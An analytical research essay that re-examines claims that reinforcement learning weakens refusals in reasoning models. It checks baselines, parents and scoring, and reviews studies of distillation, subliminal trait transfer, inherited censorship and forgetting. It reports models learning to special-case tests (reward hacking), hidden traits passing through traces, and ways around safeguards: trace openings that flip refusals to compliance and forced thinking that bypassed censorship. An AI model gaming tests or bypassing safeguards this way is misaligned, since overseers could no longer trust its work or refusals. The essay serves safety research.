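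With neutral instructions, the distilled parent of DeepScaleR and DeepCoder had a toxicity score of 23.3. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 0.3 points in DeepScaleR, to 23.6, and by 0.6 in DeepCoder, to 23.9. DeepScaleR scored 11.7 points higher than the 1.5B chat model, which scored 11.9, but 11.4 of those points were present before reinforcement learning started.

Kini and colleagues included DeepCoder to check whether training on mathematics caused the rise. DeepCoder was trained on code and showed almost the same rise, so they suggested that GRPO itself was the cause. It is much more likely that both models inherited nearly all of the rise from the same parent model.

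The stereotyping result has the same problem. GRPO's average of 11.2% under the untargeted jailbreak, the highest in this row, comes from three models that scored 22.8%, 5.6% and 5.0%. The 22.8% belongs to DeepScaleR, whose distilled parent scored 25.0%. The model that raises GRPO's average most therefore became slightly less prone to stereotyping during reinforcement learning. The 5.6% belongs to Agentica's *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*. Its parent, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, is also in the distillation group and scored 4.0%.

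This leaves the two Qwen3-4B models, whose toxicity was 26 to 27 points higher than that of their listed baseline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. These differences are hard to attribute to reinforcement learning. The original Qwen3-4B came out before that chat model, so it can't have been trained from it. The original may also not belong in the GRPO group, since Yao, Liu and colleagues classify the larger Qwen3-14B as trained on traces only. If Alibaba made the 4B model in the same way, its higher toxicity is evidence about the effects of traces.

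### Distance from a model that training never passed through

Kini and colleagues suggest that reasoning models lose their good behaviour because they drift away from the chat model. To measure this drift, they sample responses $y$ from the reasoning model $P$ and ask how much more probable each one is under $P$ than under the chat model $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\right]$$

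Kini and colleagues use the 1.5B chat model as $Q$ in all three comparisons, which they label as steps from the chat model to GRPO, distillation and SFT. On ethics questions with neutral instructions, the divergence was 19.3 for DeepScaleR (GRPO), 26.6 for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (distillation) and 409.6 for s1.1-1.5B (SFT).

Only the last label is right. DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from a mathematics base model, so neither it nor DeepScaleR was trained from the chat model. The figures for these two models measure how far each is from the chat model, which depends partly on how the chat model was trained. They can't show how far reinforcement learning moved DeepScaleR, because that would require using its parent, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as $Q$.

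In all six conditions that Kini and colleagues report, DeepScaleR is slightly closer to the chat model than the distilled model it was trained from is. Under the drift account, this would mean that reinforcement learning undid a little of the drift. I would not read much into this, though, because the measure adds up differences over every token, so a model can look closer just because it writes shorter responses.

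### Two names for the same training

The SFT and distillation groups were trained by the same method. DeepSeek-R1 generated the 1,000 traces used to train the s1.1 models in the SFT group, and an earlier R1 checkpoint generated most of the 800,000 examples used to train the R1-Distill models in the distillation group. Yet average toxicity was 41.9 for the SFT group and 20.3 for the distillation group. When given examples of refusing, the SFT group leaked personal details 82.7% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the distillation group.

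Something other than the learning method must explain gaps this large. The s1.1 models started from chat models, while the four distilled models started from base models. DeepSeek's dataset is also 800 times larger than s1.1's and includes ordinary assistant examples. s1.1-1.5B is barely a reasoning model, since it scored 42.4% on MATH-500 and 0% on AIME 2024, below the 49.8% and 6.7% of the chat model it started from.

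The scoring may explain part of the gap too. Kini and colleagues describe the s1.1 models as refusing by default, but several results suggest that many of these "refusals" are responses from which the scorer couldn't extract an answer:

- On short ethics questions, s1.1-1.5B "refused" 100% of the time when asked directly and 0% of the time after five worked examples. Examples of the answer format could easily have this effect on a model that wasn't giving its verdict in the expected form.
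- On the news questions, all three s1.1 models scored exactly 0% for giving the exact answer. But the right answer appeared inside a longer response to 6% to 10% of the 2023 questions. For s1.1-1.5B, this brings the total to 9.7%, compared with 9.0% for its parent.
- The supposedly cautious s1.1-7B rejected only 9.4% of requests for personal details after three examples of refusing, while its parent rejected 88.3%. In Yong and Bach's test, it gave at least some help with most harmful requests. It would be odd for such a model to decline 72.3% of harmless questions about everyday conduct.

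This isn't conclusive, because Kini and colleagues don't explain how they detected refusals on the ethics questions. Adding worked examples raised the recorded refusal rates of the 7B and 14B models to 81.1% and 90.2%. Those models may have run out of tokens while reasoning, or they may have declined to answer. Reading a sample of the responses would show which happened.

The accuracy figure for the SFT group is also fragile. It averages only the 7B and 14B models, because s1.1-1.5B gave no verdicts to score, and it covers only the questions on which those two models gave a verdict, about a quarter of the total.

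A similar failure could have inflated the toxicity scores. Kini and colleagues say they scored only final answers, but the s1.1 models don't mark off their thinking with the same tokens as many other reasoning models. If the scoring code missed those markers, it would have scored the thinking too, and a model that quoted a toxic passage while working out how to continue it would get a high score regardless of its instructions. Consistent with this, the s1.1 models' scores hardly changed when the instructions forbade toxic content (41.9 and 40.9). This explanation is speculative but would be easy to check.

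### Models counted as reinforcement learning only

Yong and Bach classify two of their reasoning models as trained with reinforcement learning alone. These two models are their only evidence that reinforcement learning weakens refusals without training on reasoning traces, and neither is a clear example of training with reinforcement learning alone.

The first is Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, which started from a distilled model. Yong and Bach explain in a footnote that they wanted to compare it with a model that doesn't reason. That aim is reasonable, but the resulting difference includes the effect of the reasoning traces. They also write in the footnote that the distilled model came from a Qwen2.5 chat model, but DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The baseline is therefore neither the distilled model Nvidia started from nor the model DeepSeek started from.

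The second is UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, which was trained on about 47,000 mathematics problems. Yong and Bach list its base model only as "Qwen3", a name that covers both pretrained base models and finished reasoning models. If UniReason started from the finished Qwen3-14B, it had probably learned from traces before its reinforcement learning began. If it started from the pretrained base, it had reinforcement learning without trace training, but that base had never been trained as an assistant and may have rarely refused requests in the first place. In that case, a Qwen3 chat model's low attack success rate could not be used to measure what reinforcement learning changed.

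### How the wrong baseline reverses a result

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B shows how much the choice can matter. Kini and colleagues compare it with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but DeepSeek made it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Cho and colleagues happened to test both of these models on I-BeaverTails, along with the general base model Qwen2.5-7B. They did not test the distilled model, so suppose that it would give harmful responses to 40% of the prompts:

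| Baseline | Baseline's harmful responses | Apparent effect of distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat model) | 14.3% | +25.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general base model) | 26.1% | +13.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (actual parent) | 62.6% | −22.6 points |

The same invented score is evidence that distillation makes a model much more harmful, or much less. The reason is clear if we split the usual comparison into two parts:

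$$D(\text{distilled}) - D(\text{chat}) = \big[D(\text{distilled}) - D(\text{parent})\big] + \big[D(\text{parent}) - D(\text{chat})\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the training. The second is 48.3 points here, whatever the distilled model scores. Any distilled score between 14.3% and 62.6% would therefore look like an increase when compared with the chat model and a decrease when compared with the parent. The second bracket is also large on Cho and colleagues' other four sets of prompts, between 31.5 and 49 points.

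Comparing a distilled model with its actual parent can still leave the effect of the traces unclear. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed little caution to begin with, so training on traces could not reduce it much. If the distilled model did better, the cause might be the ordinary assistant examples in DeepSeek's dataset rather than the traces. To test whether traces destroy refusals, it is better to start from a model that refuses, as was done for s1.1 and R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

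The comparison with the chat model is useful to someone who is choosing which of two 7B models to deploy and wants to know which is safer, because the models' ancestry doesn't matter for that purpose. But it is a mistake to treat the difference in safety as the effect of distillation.

### What to check before trusting a pair

Most of these problems are visible in a model card or in the appendix of a paper. Before reading a difference between two models as the effect of training, it is worth checking:

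- Whether the baseline is the exact checkpoint that training started from. A family name isn't enough, since a chat model, a general base model and a mathematics base model of the same size can differ by almost 50 points. Cho and colleagues' list of models is a good example, because it gives the starting checkpoint for every run.
- What had already happened to that checkpoint. DeepCoder's card names its parent in one line, but the parent's name has to lead the reader on to DeepSeek's own list.
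- Whether two groups with different labels really had different training, and whether their averages cover models with the same parents and sizes.
- Whether the scorer separated refusals from missing or unreadable answers.

### What reinforcement learning adds to a distilled model

Once we know that DeepScaleR came from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Kini and colleagues' results become more useful. They tested both models, so we can subtract the distilled parent and see what reinforcement learning added. The scores are in percent, except for toxicity:

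| Measure | Chat model | Distilled parent | DeepScaleR | Change from chat model | Change from parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 11.93 | 23.29 | 23.59 | +11.66 | +0.30 |
| Toxicity, instructions forbid it | 10.49 | 17.95 | 18.52 | +8.03 | +0.57 |
| Stereotyping, neutral instructions | 16.00 | 39.00 | 43.04 | +27.04 | +4.04 |
| Stereotyping, targeted jailbreak | 5.00 | 23.00 | 19.67 | +14.67 | −3.33 |
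| Stereotyping, untargeted jailbreak | 6.00 | 25.00 | 22.83 | +16.83 | −2.17 |
| Late-2025 news questions, refusals | 29.13 | 13.48 | 13.91 | −15.22 | +0.43 |
| Details leaked, no examples | 97.22 | 70.72 | 77.17 | −20.05 | +6.45 |
| Details leaked, after examples of disclosing | 96.33 | 40.00 | 50.50 | −45.83 | +10.50 |
| Details leaked, after examples of refusing | 42.17 | 4.56 | 6.44 | −35.73 | +1.88 |

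Reinforcement learning made little difference to results on toxicity, stereotyping and news questions, even though the training was strong enough to improve the model's mathematics. By Luo and colleagues' figures, it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 29% to 43%, a much larger gain than the one in Cho and colleagues' 32B model. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics without making it noticeably more toxic.

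The apparent effect of reinforcement learning on privacy reverses depending on which model DeepScaleR is compared with. Comparison with the chat model suggests that reinforcement learning protects personal details, but DeepScaleR leaked more than its distilled parent in all three conditions. Ability may account for some of this increase, because a model that more often manages to produce an answer will leak more even if it is no more likely to disclose when it does answer. After examples of disclosure, the parent neither leaked nor refused in about 53% of cases, compared with 45% for DeepScaleR.

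This subtraction measures only what reinforcement learning adds after trace training, and the effect could be different for a model that was never trained on traces. The distilled parent had also lost much of the chat model's good behaviour, or had never had it, so reinforcement learning had less of it to damage.

The pair also lacks a result on willingness to help with harmful requests, which is what most of the debate is about. Kini and colleagues didn't test DeepScaleR on such requests. Yong and Bach tested Nemotron on them, but their nine reasoning models don't include R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Running the same requests on that model would show how much of Nemotron's willingness to help predates Nvidia's reinforcement learning.

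## Whether the traces carry the teacher's reinforcement learning

Comparing DeepScaleR with its parent, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, treats the parent as the model without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek never rewarded the parent's own attempts, but it had already used reinforcement learning to train the checkpoint that wrote most of the parent's 800,000 training examples, and it then kept only the reasoning traces with correct answers. If a distilled model games its tasks, it may have learned to do so from text written by a model trained with reinforcement learning.

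The teacher's training could affect the student in three ways. The traces may openly show a habit, such as looking for a way to pass a test. The filter may keep traces with the habit more often than those without it. Or the text may contain statistical patterns that no reader would notice but that change a model trained on them.

### Filtering as a form of reward

Let $\pi_T(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher writes trace $y$ for problem $x$, and let $c(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. After filtering, the student learns from the distribution

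$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)\, c(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_T(y' \mid x)\, c(x,y')}$$

Correct traces get a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of 0. A simple form of reinforcement learning would use the same weights on the student's attempts instead of the teacher's.

Filtering traces for correct answers can make a bad habit more common in the data than in the teacher. Suppose a teacher tries to solve a hard problem honestly 90% of the time and succeeds in a fifth of those attempts. In the other 10%, it uses a shortcut that always gives the right answer. The filter keeps 18% of all traces as honest successes and 10% as shortcuts, so shortcuts make up about 36% of the traces the student imitates.

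*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers a related conjecture about why models use shortcuts on science questions. If only the final answer earns a reward, guessing an answer and checking it is always better than giving up, and a correct guess earns the same reward as a correct derivation. A filter that checks only final answers also accepts both.

DeepSeek's filter was sometimes stricter than that. For questions that a simple program couldn't mark, *DeepSeek-R1* describes having DeepSeek-V3 judge the response against the reference answer, with an example prompt that covers the reasoning as well as the conclusion. DeepSeek has not released the 800,000 examples, so it is hard to tell how many shortcuts got through. A direct test would be to train one student on filtered traces and another on a random sample of the same teacher's traces.

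### Honest answers that teach cheating

Filtering out every dishonest solution might not prevent a model from learning to cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) trained a model only on honest solutions, and it cheated more afterwards.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which expected a wrong output, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. A system prompt encouraged it to do this, and it did so 28% of the time. The researchers then selected solutions without special cases, removed the encouraging prompt, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them. On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model wrote special cases significantly more often than the original. When the researchers left the encouraging prompt in the training data, the rate fell.

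The reasoning in the traces probably explains this. The model mentioned the tests in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered a workaround for the incorrect tests but decided to write the correct code first. The answer was honest, but training on the trace also taught the model to think about workarounds.

The dataset had only 146 examples, so it was possible to check many of them by hand. Azarbal found and removed two or three special cases that the automated judge had missed. The result also appeared in a multiple-choice version of the task, which didn't need a judge to detect cheating.

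Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. But in every model, training without the encouraging prompt led to more cheating than training with it. This suggests that the visible reasoning matters, since hidden patterns usually don't transfer between different models. The same traces can also raise or lower cheating, depending on how much the student cheated before training.

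This result shows that the effect is possible in distilled models, but not that it explains their behavior. The teacher focused on passing tests because of a prompt, not reinforcement learning, and Azarbal and colleagues think that this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models cheat today. They also haven't trained a model on the answers alone, which would show whether the reasoning is responsible. But a teacher that learned to focus on tests through reinforcement learning would presumably write similar traces without any prompt. A distilled model that games its tasks is therefore weak evidence that rewards are harmless, even if someone has checked that every answer in its training data is honest.

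### Habits that students share

The best evidence against simple copying is that the 1,000 traces behind the s1.1 models contain none of the common excuses that those models make for harmful requests. The excuses must come from somewhere else, perhaps from the parent model or from a broader habit that R1's traces teach, such as treating every prompt as a problem to solve. Searching the traces for specific phrases can't rule out such a habit.

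Yamaguchi and colleagues found a habit that two of R1's students do share. They took opening sentences that R1-Distill-Llama-8B had written in response to a request about identity theft, and made both that model and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B continue from them. These are the average StrongREJECT scores over 15 attempts, where 1 is full compliance:

| How the trace opens | Llama-8B student | Qwen-7B student |
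|---|---|---|
| The model came across a "really concerning question" | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Someone is asking the model how to commit identity theft | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| The model is trying to figure out how someone might do it | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| The same, with "could" for "might" and a single stolen card | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| The model is trying to figure out how to educate someone on doing it | 0.18 | 0.58 |

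Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students may have inherited these associations from their teacher. That is possible, but the meaning of the openings could also explain the associations. A trace naturally leads to a refusal if it begins by describing a worrying request, and to an answer if it begins by working on the problem. Showing inheritance would require finding that the same openings have less effect on a reasoning model with a different teacher.

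### Inherited censorship

A disposition is easier to trace if it is peculiar to the teacher. R1 avoids many political questions about China that most other models answer. It usually leaves the thinking section empty and then either repeats the Chinese government's position or refuses to answer.

The studies disagree about whether the distilled models inherited R1's censorship. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored but that three other models did not flag as unsafe. The six distilled models censored 0.15% to 0.30% of them, compared with 13.4% for DeepSeek-V3.

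By contrast, *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) reports a great deal of censorship in three of the same models. It used 1,455 politically sensitive prompts and 513 harmful ones:

| Distilled model | Harmful prompts refused | Sensitive prompts refused | Sensitive prompts with no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 6.6% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Qwen-7B | 23.0% | 32.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen-32B | 25.7% | 43.6% | 74.8% |

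The choice of prompts probably explains part of the disagreement. Naseh and colleagues removed prompts that were unsafe in their own right, and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of an existing set of China-related prompts. But the choice of prompts can't explain all of the disagreement, because the distilled models refused sensitive prompts more often than openly harmful ones.

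A difference in formatting could explain much of the rest. DeepSeek recommends starting each response with the marker that opens the thinking section and a line break, so that the model can't skip its reasoning. Naseh and colleagues found that making R1 start thinking got around its censorship on 97.86% of their prompts. If their software added the marker and line break when they tested the distilled models, it would have removed most of the censorship they were looking for. The few censored responses they did find fit this explanation, because nearly all of them had some reasoning before the refusal. This is a guess, but it could be tested by running the same prompts with and without the marker and line break.

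The Qwen students are also an imperfect test because their parents come from a Chinese company too. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) finds an internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model. The students' parents are older than Qwen3 but may have had similar leanings. Some of the sensitive prompts were chosen because an earlier Qwen chat model refused them. The empty thinking section is harder to attribute to the parents, since they had never learned DeepSeek's format. The students left it empty for 60% to 75% of sensitive prompts but for no more than 3% of harmless ones.

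R1-Distill-Llama-70B avoids this problem. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, had models list topics they shouldn't discuss, used each topic to find more, and tested whether the models refused requests about them. The distilled model refused requests about topics such as Taiwan, protests and human rights, while its parent, Llama 3.3, answered them. Because this compares the model with its exact parent, it is good evidence that DeepSeek's training data passed on the censorship.

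Reinforcement learning may not be why the students give censored answers with an empty thinking section. About 200,000 of DeepSeek's examples came from V3's pipeline, and DeepSeek gave no chain of thought for some simple questions. If those examples included censored answers with empty thinking sections, the students could have learned the behaviour from ordinary fine-tuning data rather than from a reasoning trace or a reward.

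A few such examples would have been enough. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-7B chat model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 of these answers, the model gave censored responses to 82% of 200 new prompts about Taiwan, and with 30 it did so for 95.5%. Its scores on mathematics and science hardly changed. A dataset can therefore teach an unrelated disposition even if a random sample of it appears to contain only mathematics.

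### Hidden patterns in the text

Reading every example might still not be enough, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered and called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a teacher told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers developed the same preference, even though a filter had removed any reference to it. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with code and reasoning traces. Correct traces about arithmetic could therefore pass on a disposition unrelated to arithmetic.

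There is an important condition. The effect mostly appears when the teacher and student start from the same base model. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation. Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activations in a fairly constant direction, which they estimate as

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

where $h$ is the model's activation and $x$ is an unrelated request, such as one for more numbers. Adding this vector to the model's activations produces much of the preference without the prompt. It also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. When a copy of the same model learns to predict those numbers, it develops a similar vector of its own, and the love of owls comes with it.

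Two further tests support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. When they reversed the student's shift along the vector it had learned, more than half of the trait disappeared.

The explanation also suggests why the effect rarely transfers between models. A vector for owls in one model affects its choice of numbers in ways that depend on that model's internals, so another model gains little by imitating it. In Blank and colleagues' tests, a model's own vector made its text easier to predict, but vectors from OLMo 3 made Qwen2.5's numbers harder to predict.

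Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, which adds a small number of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also found the underlying vectors with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, but the vectors were weaker and less consistent. Developers usually use full fine-tuning for large distillation runs, so the effect may be less of a concern there than the laboratory results suggest.

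When a trait does transfer, it can persist through repeated distillation. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built chains of ten students, each starting from the same base model and trained only on numbers from the model before it. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. That rate fell to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth. The base model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. The team chose two of the three teachers because more of those teachers' output passed the filter, so other chains might lose the trait faster.

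Vo and colleagues also found that a standard test can miss the trait. When they removed the default system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted towards the teachers'. A test of a distilled model might likewise miss an inherited disposition because its prompt differs from the one used in training.

A student may also acquire a trait that is only close to the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much training a student on one teacher's text raised the probability of each of 30 related answers. In one condition, the text included solutions to school mathematics problems. Across all conditions, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of cases. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.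 If other dispositions transfer as colour preferences do, a researcher who tests students only for the teacher's exact form of cheating could miss a related one.

### Which students hidden patterns could reach

DeepSeek trained R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, while the six released students started from Qwen and Llama models, so hidden patterns probably don't explain anything these students share with R1. The same is true of the s1.1 models, which learned from R1's traces but started from Qwen chat models.

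The condition isn't absolute. Vo and colleagues cite Aden-Ali and colleagues, who found that a trait could pass between different architectures through ordinary language, and who suggest that earlier attempts mostly failed because they used numbers. Reasoning traces are much closer to ordinary language than to lists of numbers, so some transfer from R1 to Qwen or Llama remains possible.

R1-Dev3 is the student most at risk of picking up hidden patterns from its teacher's traces, because DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base on traces from a checkpoint with that same base. If Dev3 gamed its tasks, those patterns would be a plausible cause. In this respect, it is a worse control than the smaller students, even though it has the same base model as R1-Zero.

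Students from the teacher's own family are an intermediate case. Alibaba distilled Qwen3-8B from the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, which had been through reinforcement learning. The two models probably share much of their pretraining data, but models of different sizes can't start from identical weights. Whether the hidden route works for such a pair needs to be tested.

In Ren and colleagues' experiment, traces from a Qwen teacher also made InternLM2.5-20B, a student from a different model family, much more compliant with harmful requests. This suggests that the visible text caused the change, or simply that the student had learned to think at length.

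Reinforcement learning may also carry such influence. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train small student models to write invented words or numbers. The judge that provided the reward was a copy of the student's base model that had acquired a preference for a particular animal. The student received only its own text and the scores, yet its preferences moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings at a 5% false-discovery rate. The shifts were small, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from another model family.

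A program that checks mathematical answers has no preferences to pass on, so this doesn't apply to the purest forms of RLVR. It could apply to a model whose rewards come from a language model, as some of R1's did. R1-Zero had only rule-based rewards, but its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, may have learned indirectly from other models. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages used to pretrain it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

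### R1's missing safety stage in its students

Comparing R1 with its distilled models does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, even though only R1 was trained with it. R1's last 400 training steps rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correct answers, and the traces used to train the distilled models came from a model that had not been through that stage.

DeepSeek's safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness model scored only the final part. Training therefore put direct pressure on R1's traces to look harmless, but not on the traces that the students copied.

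The final round of training had a large effect on R1 as an assistant. On ArenaHard, where a language model judges answers to difficult user requests, the score rose from 75.6 for R1-Dev3 to 92.3 for R1. On AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark, it rose from 62.1 to 87.6, but accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by less than 2 points. Training that changed general behaviour this much could easily have changed refusals too.

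The difference between R1 and a student therefore combines several effects:

$$D(\text{R1}) - D(\text{student}) = \Delta_{\text{correctness}} + \Delta_{\text{preferences}} + \Delta_{\text{model}}$$

The first term is the effect of rewards for correct answers, beyond whatever the traces passed on. The second is the effect of rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the third is the effect of differences in model size and parent model. Suppose R1 and a student both help with 35% of harmful requests. Rewards for correct answers might have had no effect on R1's rate, or they might have added 15 percentage points that the rewards for harmlessness then removed. Similarly, if R1 refuses more than its students, that isn't evidence that training on checkable problems makes a model safer.

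Testing R1-Dev3 would remove the difference in size and parent, but it would not separate the effects of the two kinds of reward. That would also require the checkpoint from just before the last 400 steps.

### What a distilled model's behaviour allows one to conclude

In the table below, the student's parent lacks the disposition unless the row states otherwise, and the RL-trained model has it.

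| Comparison | If the student shows the disposition | If the student does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Student and RL-trained model have the same parent; the teacher has a different base | Rewarding this model's own attempts was not necessary. The teacher's rewards may still be the cause, through visible habits or the filter. | This supports reinforcement learning as the cause, if trace training was strong enough and the test could have revealed the disposition. |
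| Student and RL-trained model have the same parent; the teacher started from it too | The same conclusion holds, but hidden patterns are another possible route. | The support for direct rewards is somewhat stronger, because hidden patterns could also have passed on the disposition and did not. |
| Several students of one teacher have unrelated bases | If all show it, visible text or long thinking is more likely than hidden patterns. | If only some lack it, their parents or sizes probably matter. |
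| The teacher never had reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning was not necessary in either the student or the teacher. | If a matched student of an RL-trained teacher does show it, the teacher's rewards probably acted through the data. |
| The final R1 is compared with its released students | Direct rewards were not necessary, but their effect on R1 remains unknown. | R1's preference rewards, its size or its parent could explain the difference, as well as its rewards for correct answers. |
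| The student's parent already had the disposition | The result can't show that the traces caused it. | Trace training removed or hid it, so the traces may have the opposite effect. |

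## Whether the learning rule or the source of the text matters

A trace-trained model and an RL-trained model with the same parent still differ in both the learning rule and the source of the text. The trace-trained model learned by imitating another model's text, while the RL-trained model learned from rewards for its own. If the trace-trained model refuses less, either difference could be responsible.

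Developers who want to keep a model's refusals should avoid supervised fine-tuning if imitation itself weakens them. If the cause is instead that the model trains on text it didn't write, developers could keep using supervised fine-tuning as long as the model writes its own examples. Research on forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a model learns new ones, mostly suggests that the text is the cause. But this research covers abilities much better than dispositions such as refusal.

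### Learning from a model's own text

On-policy text comes from the current model, while off-policy text comes from any other source, including an older version of the same model. Reinforcement learning only makes the model's own attempts more or less likely. Supervised fine-tuning raises a token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token, so its effect is strongest on text the model was least likely to write.

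The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the contrast with the two directions of KL divergence. Let $P$ be the target distribution and $Q$ the model in training:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right] \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\left[\log \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right]$$

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence, where the samples come from the target distribution, so the model has to cover everything in the training text. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL divergence, where the samples come from the model itself.

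*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy problem to show that reinforcement learning can forget less than supervised fine-tuning, depending on the model's starting shape. One bell curve stands for old knowledge and another for the new task. If the model itself starts as two bell curves, reinforcement learning moves one of them to the new task and leaves the other nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning loses 0.12 of the overlap with the old curve. If the model is a single bell curve, reinforcement learning loses 0.70 of the overlap and supervised fine-tuning 0.64. This second result fits the usual intuition that reinforcement learning should forget more, because it can abandon old behaviour and move everything to the new task. Chen and colleagues argue that real language models are more like the two-curve case. They acknowledge that this is only an intuition,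 but their experiments fit it.

### What the forgetting experiments found

Chen and colleagues trained four small chat models on one task at a time and measured how much each lost on the others. The supervised models learned from correct answers by a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. These are the results for the two largest students, in percentage points (a negative loss is a slight improvement):

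| Student | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
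| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in its KL penalty, in how it weights attempts and in its use of on-policy text. Chen and colleagues removed the first two in turn, and the results left on-policy text as the remaining explanation for GRPO's low forgetting. Without the KL penalty, the balance of gains and losses stayed about the same, except for the Llama models on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't score attempts against each other, learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot almost as little.

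How recently the text was written also mattered. Models trained on correct answers they had written before training began still forgot a lot, while models that wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data forgot little or nothing. Both versions are supervised fine-tuning, so imitation alone is not enough to cause severe forgetting.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached the same conclusion with a neater design. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with four methods:

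| | Model's own current text | Fixed text from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Learns only from correct answers | 1–0 Reinforce | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Also learns to avoid wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce gives every correct attempt a weight of 1 and every wrong one a weight of 0, so the model learns only by imitating its own correct attempts. It preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which contrasts right and wrong answers from other sources, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The source of the text therefore mattered much more than whether training penalised mistakes.

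Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with the KL divergence between the parent and the trained model on the new task. The larger the divergence, the more the model forgets, regardless of the training method. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in language models. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the perfect solution closest to the parent.

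If distance from the parent determines how much a model forgets, supervised fine-tuning on well-chosen text should be as safe as reinforcement learning. In the image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues identified the correct labels closest to the parent's own predictions, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also fine-tuned a model on the outputs of an RL-trained one, and it matched the RL-trained model's balance between learning and forgetting, so distillation isn't inherently destructive. DeepSeek's students, by contrast, imitated long traces from a much larger model of a different family, and those traces were probably far from anything the students' parent models would have written.

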